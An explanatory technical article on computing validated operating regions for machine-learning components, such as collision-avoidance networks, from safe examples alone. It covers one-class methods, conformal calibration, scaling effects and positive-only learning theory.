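# Defining validated operating regions for deployed models from safe examples only

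## What a validated operating region is and why unsafe examples are often missing

A validated operating region is the set of inputs or conditions in which engineers intend a system to work and have evidence that it behaves safely. Machine-learning models in safety-related roles need such a region because nobody can check them on every possible input. One way to define the region is to collect inputs on which the model has passed a check, then rely on the model only for inputs close enough to those. Often the collected examples are all safe, so no failures show where the boundary should be. It is then unclear whether the boundary marks where the model is reliable, and what happens to the boundary when conditions change.

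Aircraft collision avoidance is one example. ACAS X, the next generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems, needs more memory than current avionics hardware offers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce its advice using less memory. The vertical version of such a network takes two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical rates, the time until their closest approach, and the previous advisory, and returns one of nine advisories. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, collected 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for a horizontal one.

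Suppose engineers have checked the network on every state in such a log and found no failures. An aircraft is now climbing at 1,400 feet per minute towards an intruder 450 feet above it, eighteen seconds before closest approach. The log does not contain this state, but it contains others a little higher or a little later. The engineers must decide whether the network's success on those states is a reason to rely on its advisory in this one.

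Gaps of this kind are common even in large logs. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the states of a vertical collision-avoidance system into cells of 30 feet by 200 feet per minute by one second, and counted how many of them a log of 1.97 million rows had reached. The log had reached 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36 per cent, with an average of about 300 rows per occupied cell. They then removed the cells that were irrelevant to a collision because the aircraft were too far apart to meet in time or were already diverging. That left 76,416 cells, of which the log had reached 2,001. The log came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage, so further runs could fill many of the gaps. But the count of 192,000 assumes an intruder in level flight and ignores the previous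 advisory. Including both variables at full resolution gives 55,296,000 cells.

### Declared regions and computed envelopes

In driving and aviation, the stated conditions under which a system should work are called its operational design domain (ODD). The British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), takes its definition from the driving standard SAE J3016. An ODD can restrict the weather, place, time of day and kind of road or traffic. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term to a single machine-learning component and asks for more detail, namely the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters, since the acceptable range of one may depend on the value of another. EASA (2026) has since put a third issue of the paper out for comment,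 so the wording may change.

An ODD in this sense is a declaration. An *envelope* is a boundary that an algorithm computes from data, accepting inputs close enough to verified ones and rejecting the rest. (A "flight envelope", the permitted combinations of altitude and speed, is a declared region despite its name.) Christensen and colleagues combine the two ideas by computing an ODD from records after the fact, for systems too complicated for experts to specify one beforehand.

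The verified inputs, on which someone has checked the system's behaviour and found it safe, are *positive examples*. A *negative example* is an input that engineers know to be unsafe or outside the operating region. An envelope makes a *false inclusion* when it accepts an unsafe input, so that someone relies on the model where it fails. It makes a *false exclusion* when it rejects a safe input, so that a pilot, for example, loses a good advisory. Papers often call a false inclusion a "false positive", but where "positive" means "alarm", a false positive is a false exclusion.

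### Three claims that are easy to merge

People may infer three claims when an envelope accepts an input, and each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the input resembles inputs on which the model passed its checks, that the model will behave safely on it, and that deployment will keep producing similar inputs.

We can compute how closely a new input x resembles the positive examples by measuring its distance d(x) to the nearest one. A simple envelope accepts x when d(x) ≤ r, for some chosen radius r. Concluding that accepted inputs are safe requires a further assumption, that no unsafe input lies within r of any positive example. Positive examples alone cannot refute this assumption, however many we collect.

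The premise is hard to satisfy for the collision-avoidance network. Its inputs are mostly continuous and its output is one of nine advisories, so the output must switch from one advisory to another at certain states. Two states on either side of a switch can be arbitrarily close together. If the network switches slightly too late, the states where it gives the wrong advisory are very close to positive examples, the states where it passed.

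Stefani and colleagues make the same distinction about coverage. They count a cell as covered once a single scenario falls in it, which shows that someone ran the system there but not whether it behaved correctly. Christensen and colleagues also state that their computed region follows the density of operational data, which does not prove safety.

The claim about future inputs is more about the model's surroundings than about the model itself. EASA calls a data set representative when the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to that of the inputs in the intended application, so a set that was representative last year may no longer be. An envelope could classify every input correctly and still be of little use because the inputs have changed and most now fall outside it. The University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles separates the duty to operate safely within defined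 conditions from the duty to detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. An envelope helps with detection, but evidence of safe operation inside the conditions has to come from elsewhere.

### Why unsafe examples are scarce

With enough unsafe examples, an ordinary two-class classification algorithm could place the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In safety work, unsafe examples are often missing, partly because mature systems rarely fail. If a collision-avoidance network gave a dangerous advisory in one state out of 100,000, a log of 622,110 states would contain about six such states. One could infer very little from six points about the shape of the unsafe set in a space of four or five dimensions.

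Engineers also can't just collect more unsafe examples. Nobody will fly two aircraft at each other to find out where the advisories fail, and nobody will wreck helicopter gearboxes or push a nuclear plant out of its normal state to get data. Gearboxes and nuclear plants are two of the standard applications for methods that learn from normal data alone. Simulation removes the danger, but it can produce only the failures that the simulator represents.

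Failures are also too varied to list. A healthy gearbox behaves much the same from day to day, while a broken one may have a cracked tooth, a dry bearing or a loose sensor, and an example of the first fault reveals little about the other two. This limits even methods that can use unsafe examples, or negatives. The procedure of Christensen and colleagues shrinks the computed region until it excludes every known negative, but an unsafe area can remain inside if nobody has sampled it.

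Finally, some failures are unknown until the system is in use. They may depend on a condition that no one recorded, in which case even a thorough search through the recorded variables would miss them. Some methods compensate for the lack of unsafe examples by placing artificial points in the empty parts of the space and treating them as negatives. Nobody has checked the model at those points, so these methods rely on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe, and they will reject safe inputs wherever that assumption is false.

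### What "verified safe" can mean

The safe examples are also imperfect, because "verified safe" covers evidence of very different strength. The strongest evidence comes from running the system on the input and comparing the output with a requirement or a trusted reference. This is possible in collision avoidance because the networks are compressed copies of an existing policy, so an engineer can look up the advisory that the original gives in the same state. More often, an expert judges the output acceptable, and the reliability of that judgment depends on the expert and on how visible the error is. The weakest evidence is that the input appears in an operational log and no one reported an incident.

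An absence of incidents is poor evidence of safety because most errors do no harm. A pilot may ignore a bad advisory, or the intruder may turn away. If, in a hypothetical case, a network errs in one state out of 200 and one error in 50 leads to a report, then 98 per cent of the errors enter the log as positive examples. In a log of 622,110 states, about 3,000 unsafe states would be labelled "safe". Since an envelope accepts whatever lies near a positive example, it would also accept the states around each of them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recorded data remain inside their region, and they did not test how well it withstands wrong labels.

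Errors in data handling have a similar effect. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give an example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. A record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is well above the region's 15,000-foot ceiling, but a processing error changes the altitude to 2,000 feet, which puts the record well inside the region. They and EASA both call such a point an *inlier* and note that it is hard to tell from good data.

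### Where the idea comes from

Learning a boundary from normal data alone predates modern machine learning. In *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, Devroye and Wise (1980) treated detecting abnormal behaviour as estimating the *support* of a probability distribution, the region where its probability lies. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) describes their estimate as the union of equal balls around the observed points. An observation outside all the balls counts as abnormal.

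In the 1990s, neural network researchers took up the same task for gearboxes and electric motors. In 1996 Moya and Hush named it *one-class classification*, which means learning to recognise a class from examples of that class alone. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) states the goal in a form that later work often repeats. Given data from a distribution P, the goal is to find a simple region such that a new point from P falls outside it with a probability fixed in advance, say 5 per cent. If P is the distribution of safe inputs, this probability is the rate at which the region wrongly excludes safe inputs. The goal sets no corresponding rate for wrongly including unsafe inputs, because P contains none.

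### Benign and harmful shift

The goal also assumes that new points come from P. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system receives in deployment and those its makers used to build and check it. A *benign shift* is one where the inputs look new but the system still behaves safely. For example, Kaakai and colleagues describe a component whose stated region for take-off ends at Mach 0.4, a speed that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If the component still gives correct outputs at Mach 0.45, the arrival of cargo aircraft is a benign shift. An envelope fitted to the lighter aircraft would reject the new inputs, and every rejection would be a false exclusion.

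Shift can also do harm without moving an input outside the envelope. In the vertical collision-avoidance data of Christensen and colleagues, the intruder always flies level. They left its vertical rate out of the distance calculation because a constant cannot help distinguish one state from another. If intruders began to climb in deployment, the envelope would treat each one as a level intruder with the same remaining values and accept it, even though nobody had done the checks for climbing aircraft. Only a separate test on vertical rate would catch the change. EASA uses the term *novelty* for an input that lies inside the region only because the description lacks a parameter. No threshold on a distance computed from the remaining parameters can reveal it.

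### How researchers score an envelope

Researchers measure the two kinds of error by applying an envelope to test inputs they know to be safe or unsafe. The counts below are hypothetical and assume a test set of 800 safe and 200 unsafe inputs.

| | Envelope accepts | Envelope rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe input | 640 | 160 (false exclusions) | 800 |
| Unsafe input | 10 (false inclusions) | 190 | 200 |

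*Precision* is the share of accepted inputs that are safe, 640 of 650, or 98.5 per cent. *Recall* is the share of safe inputs that the envelope accepts, 640 of 800, or 80 per cent. The false-exclusion rate is the share of safe inputs it rejects, the remaining 20 per cent. The false-inclusion rate is the share of unsafe inputs it accepts, 10 of 200, or 5 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on the share of safe inputs in the test set. Here 80 per cent of the inputs are safe, so an envelope that accepted everything would have a precision of 80 per cent. In the collision-avoidance tests of Christensen and colleagues, where the target was a known operating region, accepting everything would have given a precision of 0.789 for the vertical system and 0.738 for the horizontal one. Those figures are the baselines for their results. If safe and unsafe inputs were equally common, the precision of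 the envelope in the table would fall from 98.5 to 94.1 per cent, even with the same error rates.

All these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Most methods score each input by how familiar it is and let the user choose the threshold. The *ROC curve* plots the share of safe inputs accepted against the share of unsafe inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unsafe one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for perfect separation. The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall in the same way. For an uninformative score, the area under this curve (AUPR) is about the share of safe inputs in the test set, 0.8 in the example, so AUPR values are not comparable between test sets with different shares of safe inputs.

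The area under the ROC curve averages over many thresholds that no operator would choose, so many papers also report an error rate at a fixed detection rate. Some set the threshold so that the envelope accepts 95 per cent of the safe inputs, 760 of the 800, and report the share of unsafe inputs it also accepts. If it accepted 60 of the 200 unsafe inputs, the rate would be 30 per cent, which a respectable area under the curve could easily hide. Other papers set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the unsafe inputs and report how many safe ones raise an alarm. Both quantities are called the "false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate".

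Safe examples alone fill in only the top row of the table. Held-out safe inputs are enough to estimate recall and the false-exclusion rate, but precision, both areas and the false-inclusion rate require unsafe inputs. Anyone who reports those metrics has therefore found unsafe examples somewhere, perhaps by working with a system whose true region is known or by using another data set as a substitute for the failures. The score does not measure how closely those substitutes match the failures of a real deployment.

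## How a distance-based envelope is built from safe examples

To build an envelope, engineers turn each safe example into a vector, choose how to measure the distance from a new input's vector to those vectors, and set a cut-off distance beyond which the system stops relying on the model. They also decide what the system does instead. Safe examples can support a guarantee only about the cut-off, and that guarantee limits only how often the system excludes safe inputs. The other choices are judgements, and changing one of them can change whether the same input falls inside the envelope.

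### Turning inputs into vectors

A collision-avoidance state is already a short list of numbers, but an image or a paragraph of text must first be converted to a vector. Engineers usually pass it through a neural network and use the values at an internal layer, which are called a *learned representation*.

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two vectors is the square root of the summed squared differences of their coordinates. If one coordinate is in feet and another in seconds, how much each one counts depends on the choice of units. The usual remedy is to rescale every coordinate to a common range. Christensen and colleagues map each coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1 and prove that changing the units then leaves their envelope unchanged. The envelope still depends on which values are mapped to −1 and 1. In their aviation experiments, they took these values from the known operating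 region, which most projects don't have.

A log may contain the same state hundreds of times. These repeats show how often the state occurs but give no information about the states around it. Christensen and colleagues merge records that are within the recording resolution of each other before building the envelope, because copies reduce the measured gaps between neighbours to zero.

### The shapes that different rules draw

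The simple rule d(x) ≤ r accepts a union of balls around the positive examples, which can have holes and separate pieces. A common variant uses dₖ(x), the distance to the k-th nearest positive example. The rule dₖ(x) ≤ r accepts x when at least k positive examples lie within r of it, so the region is where k or more balls overlap. With k = 5, one unsafe state wrongly logged as safe cannot create an accepted region by itself, but an isolated cluster of four truly safe examples is also excluded.

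*Mahalanobis distance* replaces the individual examples with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how many standard deviations an input x is from the mean of the safe examples, after allowing for correlations between coordinates. Setting a threshold on D defines a region whose boundary is an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions). Changing a coordinate's units doesn't affect D, because the covariance changes with them. But a single ellipse has to cover all the data, even if the data aren't elliptical.

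The *convex hull* is the smallest convex set that contains every example, and it doesn't depend on a distance measure. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, point out that a hull ignores holes in the data, gaps between clusters and inward-curving boundaries, so being inside it is at best a necessary condition for relying on a model. They therefore examine the shape of the data before choosing a boundary. They link any two examples closer than ε, gradually raise ε, and record the range of ε over which separate pieces and holes persist. If a gap or hole persists over a wide range, they fit a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise they use the hull.

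That machine has a close relative, *support vector data description* (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, introduced under a slightly different name. SVDD looks for the smallest sphere around the data. It chooses a centre a and radius R to minimise

R² + C Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢ is the amount by which example i lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for this. The function φ maps inputs into another space, usually with far more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to an irregular region of the original space. The solution needs only the inner products φ(x)·φ(y), which a *kernel function* k(x, y) gives directly, so there is no need to compute φ itself. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where a larger c makes distant points count as more similar.

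The *one-class support vector machine* of Schölkopf and colleagues uses a flat boundary in the mapped space instead of a sphere. It separates the data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, minimising

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νN) Σξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

for N examples. The resulting rule accepts x when Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ. The weights βᵢ are zero for examples well inside the boundary, so the envelope needs to store only the others, the support vectors. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share of training examples left outside. In one of their two-dimensional illustrations, with ν = 0.5 and c = 0.5, a few stray points in a corner had almost no influence on the boundary. Lowering ν to 0.1 brought them into play, and so did keeping ν at 0.5 and narrowing the kernel to c = 0.1. Both settings are ways of deciding whether a stray point is noise or a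 small safe region, and safe data alone do not settle that.

With a linear kernel, where φ changes nothing, the two methods draw quite different shapes. SVDD draws a circle, and the one-class machine draws a straight line with everything on one side accepted, however far away. With a Gaussian kernel they coincide. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) proves that they are equivalent whenever all the mapped training points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a Gaussian kernel always puts them there, since k(x, x) = exp(0) = 1. To see why this matters, expand the squared distance from a mapped point to the centre:

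‖φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2a·φ(x) + ‖a‖².

Only the middle term depends on x, so a point is close to the centre exactly when its inner product with the centre is large. The one-class machine uses the same test, with w in place of a. The two penalties match when C = 1/(νN).

### An affinity built from neighbour gaps

Christensen and colleagues also place a Gaussian on each positive example, but they skip the optimisation. Example i contributes a local affinity

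αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)²/σᵢₖ²),

which is 1 at the example and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the contributions as

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and accept x when α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. If each αᵢ were the probability of an independent event, α would be the probability that at least one of the events happened. Two contributions of 0.5 give 0.75, and the total never exceeds 1. The formula also shows another problem with repeated records, since two copies of an example would turn its 0.5 into 0.75 with no new evidence.

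The widths σᵢₖ come from the gaps between neighbours. Let m be the median distance from an example to its nearest neighbour, and let gᵢₖ be the gap between example i and its own nearest neighbour along coordinate k. With the default settings,

σᵢₖ² = (κ − λ) exp(−gᵢₖ/m) + λ, where κ = (s·m)² and s = √(ln N).

The constant λ = κe⁻¹⁰ is a small floor that keeps the arithmetic stable. A kernel reaches its maximum width along a coordinate, s median gaps, when the neighbour gap along that coordinate is zero. For the 622,110 states of the vertical collision-avoidance system, s is about 3.65. A gap of one median reduces the width to 61 per cent of the maximum, and a gap of five medians to about 8 per cent.

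An isolated example gets a narrow kernel, whereas density estimation with variable widths usually gives such points wide kernels to smooth over sparse data. The narrow kernel is more cautious for an operating region, because one safe example far from the others is weak evidence about the conditions around it. However, the envelope will then leave out safe conditions that rarely appear in the log.

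### Setting the cut-off with held-out safe examples

Tax and Duin (2001) explain that any such cut-off is hard to set because examples from a single class support only the inner side of the boundary, so they give little indication of how tightly it should fit in each direction. In *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, Carlevaro and Mongelli shrink an SVDD sphere until the share of unsafe test points inside falls below a chosen limit. This is sensible when unsafe test points are available, but without them only the false-exclusion rate can be controlled.

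*Conformal calibration* controls the false-exclusion rate, the share of safe inputs the envelope rejects, with very few assumptions. Engineers set aside some safe examples, build the envelope from the rest, and compute the distance score of each held-out example. For n held-out examples and a false-exclusion limit ε, they calculate k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, rounding down, and reject any new input whose distance exceeds the k-th largest held-out distance. With 19 held-out examples and a limit of 10 per cent, k = ⌊0.1 × 20⌋ = 2, so the envelope rejects any input whose distance exceeds the second-largest held-out distance.

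The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose the new safe input and the 19 held-out ones all have different distances. If these 20 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new one's distance is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest. It exceeds the second-largest calibration distance only if at most one calibration example is farther out, which means it ranks first or second among the 20. The probability of rejection is therefore 2/20, or 10 per cent, and ties can only lower it.

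When ε(n + 1) is not a whole number, the rejection rate is below the limit. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the range for scores without ties. With 25 held-out examples and a 10 per cent limit, the rate is between 2/26, about 7.7 per cent, and 10 per cent. With fewer than nine examples, k is zero, and the procedure can guarantee the 10 per cent limit only by accepting everything. For a 1 per cent limit, this happens with fewer than 99 examples.

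The argument covers only safe inputs, so it cannot limit false inclusions. Suppose an engineer replaced the distance with a random number. The ranks of the 20 inputs would still be equally likely and the envelope would still reject 10 per cent of safe inputs, but it would accept about 90 per cent of unsafe ones. A real distance score would accept even more of them if every unsafe input lay extremely close to a positive example. Calibration sets the rate at which safe inputs are rejected, whatever score is used, but the rate at which unsafe inputs are accepted depends on the quality of the score.

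The 10 per cent is also an average over all possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that a practitioner with an unlucky set can get systematically invalid results. With 19 independent examples, the actual false-exclusion rate exceeds 20 per cent when at most one of them falls among the farthest fifth of safe inputs, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸, or about 8 per cent. With 199 examples, the probability of exceeding 20 per cent is well below one in a thousand. The same paper constructs a stricter calibration that holds with high probability for the particular set used.

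The held-out examples must not be used to build the envelope. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the scoring rule stay fixed while the calibration and test data are scored. With nearest-neighbour distance, each example used to build the envelope is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Calibrating on those examples would therefore set the cut-off to zero, and the envelope would reject almost every new input.

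A random split of a log can break the condition less visibly. A log records many states from the same encounter between two aircraft, a second or so apart, so the state just before a held-out one is often among the positive examples. This makes the calibration distances too small. New encounters have no such near-copies, so the envelope rejects more of their states than the limit allows. Holding out whole encounters avoids this.

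Unsafe states mislabeled as safe push the cut-off outward. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the calibration set usually make the procedure "conservative", which in that literature means it raises fewer false alarms, but for an envelope means it accepts more states. If two of the 19 held-out "safe" states are unsafe and lie farther out than the other 17, the second-largest distance, which sets the cut-off, belongs to one of them. The envelope then accepts that unsafe state and everything nearer.

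### What happens after a rejection

A rejection is useful only if the system has a better option than following the model, such as switching to a simpler controller, alerting the pilot or withholding the advisory. Each option has its own risks. A continuous score allows a graded response. Christensen and colleagues suggest warning zones, in which a falling affinity alerts the operator or starts a degraded mode before the state crosses the boundary.

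The limit should also match the event that matters to the operator. Suppose an encounter lasts 40 scored states and the envelope rejects each safe state with a probability of 10 per cent. If the rejections were independent, 98.5 per cent of safe encounters would contain at least one. Neighbouring states resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower but could still be far above 10 per cent. An engineer who wants to interrupt at most one safe encounter in ten can score each encounter by its farthest state and calibrate the limit on those scores. The guarantee that seemed to require nineteen held-out states then requires nineteen held-out encounters.

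### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose engineers have checked a collision-avoidance network in eight states, and it gave the right advisory in all of them. The states combine altitude differences of 0, 200, 800 and 1,000 feet with times of 0 and 10 seconds before closest approach. Measured in hundreds of feet and tens of seconds, they form two clusters, one at (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1) and the other at (8, 0), (8, 1), (10, 0), (10, 1). Nobody has checked the network in state G = (5, 0.5), midway between the clusters, where the altitude difference is 500 feet and closest approach is 5 seconds away.

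The radius r determines which states the union of balls accepts. G is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04 from its nearest checked states, so the envelope accepts it once r reaches 3.04. The middle of each cluster is 1.12 from the corners, so a radius below 1.12 leaves holes inside the clusters. With r between 1.12 and 3.04, the envelope accepts the middle of both clusters and rejects G.

Suppose calibration on held-out states puts the cut-off exactly at H = (1, 1.8), a state at 100 feet and 18 seconds where the network also passed. Any method calibrated this way accepts H, and it also accepts G if it scores G as at least as familiar. The table gives both scores, first in the original units and then after rescaling each coordinate so that the eight checked states run from 0 to 1, which here means dividing the altitude coordinate by ten. In the last two rows, a higher score means more familiar.

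| Method | Original units: G, H | Accepts G? | Rescaled: G, H | Accepts G? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | inside, outside | yes | inside, outside | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0, 2.78 | yes | 0, 2.78 | yes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 3.04, 1.28 | no | 0.58, 0.81 | yes |
| Fifth-nearest-neighbour distance | 5.02, 7.05 | yes | 0.71, 1.80 | yes |
| One-class support vector machine, c = 1 | 0.00005, 0.052 | no | 0.61, 0.20 | yes |
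| Kernel affinity | 0.34, 0.81 | no | 0.20, 0.04 | yes |

The hull has no cut-off to calibrate. It contains G and excludes H, a state on which the network passed. Mahalanobis distance does worse here because G is the mean of the eight states, so its distance is zero. Any threshold that accepts a checked state therefore also accepts G.

The fifth-nearest-neighbour rule fails because each cluster has only four members. H's fifth neighbour is in the other cluster, 7.05 away, while G, halfway between the clusters, has all eight states within 5.02. A value of k that protects against wrong labels in a large cluster can therefore make the space between small clusters look more familiar than the clusters themselves.

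The kernel width matters as much for the one-class machine as the radius does for balls. With c = 100 in the original units, the machine's score at G is 0.78, above the boundary value of 0.68, so it accepts the gap. SVDD with the same kernel would also accept the gap, and SVDD with a linear kernel would produce a circle of radius 5.02 centred on G.

After rescaling, every method that had rejected G accepts it. Recalibrating does not help, because rescaling changes the order of the distances as well as their size. G is farther out than H in the original units, but after the division by ten, the 300 feet between G and the nearest checked states become a smaller distance than the 8 seconds between H and its neighbours. The range of radii that fill the clusters and exclude G shrinks from 1.12–3.04 to 0.51–0.58. Engineers routinely standardise inputs, and many would not think of it as a decision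 about safety.

The testing procedure of Schweidtmann and colleagues also depends on how the variables are scaled. In the original units, pairs of states link at ε = 1, the two clusters form at ε = 2, and they stay separate until ε = 6, so the gap is easy to see. After rescaling, states link across the gap at ε = 0.6, before the 0-second and 10-second states link at ε = 1. The procedure would then find two rows of states, separated by time, and no break at 500 feet.

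This geometry does not determine whether the network is right at 500 feet. If the network is right there, the methods that accept G are more useful. Choosing a scale requires knowing how quickly the correct advisory changes with altitude and with time, which cannot be learned from eight successes. Using probability densities instead of distances would not remove the problem. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a nonlinear change of coordinates also changes density values, so which region counts as "high density" depends on the coordinates too.

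### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

As the number of dimensions grows, random points become nearly equally far from one another. If two points are drawn at random from a cube with sides of length 1, each coordinate adds 1/6 to their squared distance on average, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The spread hardly grows, because large and small differences cancel out across coordinates. In two dimensions, the distance averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a thousand dimensions, it averages 12.9, and the standard deviation is still about 0.24.

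A change in one coordinate may therefore barely affect the distance, even when it makes the model unsafe. Suppose the model fails whenever one coordinate moves from one end of its range to the other. In the thousand-dimensional cube, that move can increase a distance of 12.91 to at most 12.95, which is far less than the ordinary variation between safe inputs. A cut-off loose enough to accept most safe inputs will also accept the inputs that cause this failure.

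Filling the space with more examples also becomes impractical as the number of dimensions n grows. Christensen and colleagues prove that for N examples spread evenly over a region, the median neighbour gap shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/n). Halving the gap therefore takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions, 32 times in five, and about a million times in twenty. The threshold in their own method also becomes harder to set, because the number of kernels close enough to contribute to a point grows quickly with n and their affinity accumulates. In their five-dimensional test case, the informative thresholds were very close to 1.

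These calculations assume that the coordinates vary independently. In real data they often vary together, so a thousand measurements may have only ten or so independent directions of variation, and distances along those directions remain informative. Learned representations are appealing largely for this reason, since they compress an image or text into features that vary in meaningful ways.

### When a learned representation merges unlike inputs

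Compressing an input into a vector discards information that a distance computed from the vector cannot recover. If two inputs have the same vector, the distance between them is zero, and every threshold that accepts one accepts the other. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative value, so −1 and −50 give the same result. Two inputs that differ only in how far they push these units below zero therefore have the same vector at that layer.

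The information a network discards depends on its training. Training a network to choose among nine advisories mainly rewards it for separating states that need different advisories. If every intruder in the training data flew level, the network's internal vectors may barely respond to vertical rate, so a climbing intruder may get nearly the same vector as a level one, even though their raw inputs differ. A harmless change, such as a different camera, may also move an image so far in the representation that the envelope wrongly excludes it.

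Calibration does not reveal when an unfamiliar input gets nearly the same vector as a familiar one, because held-out safe examples show only where safe inputs land. The risk is greater if the vectors come from the model under supervision, since the model and the envelope then tend to fail on the same inputs. If the model's internal layers represent an unfamiliar state almost exactly like a familiar one, the later layers will probably return the advisory for the familiar state, and the envelope will accept the unfamiliar state because a safe example is nearby. Computing the vectors with a separately trained network makes shared errors less likely, although two networks trained on similar data may well discard the same information.

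## What theory says can be learned from positive examples alone

Two cases are consistent with the log in the two-cluster example. In both, the network passes in all eight checked states, but in the unchecked state, 500 feet and 5 seconds from closest approach, it gives the right advisory in the first case and the wrong one in the second. The log is identical in both cases because it doesn't include that state. Any deterministic method that computes an envelope from the log therefore returns the same envelope in both. Accepting the unchecked state is a false inclusion in the second case, and rejecting it is a false exclusion in the first. Randomising the method doesn't help, because it would accept the state with the same probability in both cases.

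A larger log can narrow the possible explanations for a gap if it is representative. If a gap is safe and accounts for 1 per cent of safe operation, 500 independent records will all miss it with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A gap that stays empty in a large log is therefore either unsafe or rarely visited in safe operation, and rejecting it excludes little safe operation as long as deployment resembles the log. Learning theory builds on this by requiring only that the envelope be rarely wrong, which is easier than finding the exact boundary.

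### The closure rule

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model. Inputs come from an unknown distribution D, and the true safe region is an unknown member of a known class H of regions, such as all intervals. The learner receives independent examples from the safe part of D. Its error is the probability that an input drawn from the whole of D falls inside either its envelope or the true region, but not both. H is *learnable* if, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples brings the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every distribution and every region in H.

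The natural method is the *closure rule*, which accepts an input only if every allowed region that contains all the examples also contains that input. For a set of examples S, the envelope is the intersection

closure(S) = ⋂ {h in H : S ⊆ h}.

If the class contains the true region, then the true region is one of the regions in this intersection, so the closure lies inside it. The closure rule therefore never includes a point outside the true region, however few examples there are.

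If the assumed class doesn't contain the true safe region, the closure can include unsafe inputs. Suppose a network is safe for altitude differences of 0–200 feet and 800–1,000 feet, but engineers assume that the safe region is a single interval. If the log covers both ranges well, its closure is roughly 0–1,000 feet, which includes the unsafe differences between 200 and 800 feet. If the engineers instead allow any set of inputs as a region, the closure contains only the logged examples, so it approves no new inputs.

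The remaining errors are false exclusions, and whether more data removes them depends on how complicated the closures can be. The usual measure of this complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which members of a class can pick out every possible subset. A class is learnable from positive examples exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its members has a finite VC dimension. This 1989 result applies to learners that may output any envelope, including one outside H.

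### Why intervals are learnable and half-planes are not

The intersection of two intervals is either an interval or empty. The closure of a set of numbers is the interval from the smallest to the largest. It misses more than a share ε of safe inputs only if it misses more than ε/2 at one end, and the probability that n independent examples all fall outside a given end piece of that size is at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ. Since there are two ends, the failure probability is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ⁿ. If ε and the allowed failure probability δ are both 5 per cent, 146 examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

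The same argument works for boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each variable. A box in five variables has ten sides, and about 1,060 independent examples give the same guarantee. Many declared operating regions begin as boxes. But if the variables depend on each other in the ways EASA wants declared, the safe region isn't a box and the guarantee against false inclusions no longer applies.

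A *half-plane* is everything on one side of a straight line. Half-planes are simpler to define than boxes, and their VC dimension is only 3, so they are easy to learn from both safe and unsafe examples. But their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. However many points we place on a circle, some polygon contains exactly the ones we choose, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite.

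A version of the two-worlds argument shows why this prevents learning. In this version, a million states are spaced evenly around a circle, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. In the first world, all the states are safe and deployment visits them equally often. A log of 10,000 records contains at most 1 per cent of the states, so an envelope that is wrong on at most 10 per cent of inputs must accept about nine in ten of the states missing from the log.

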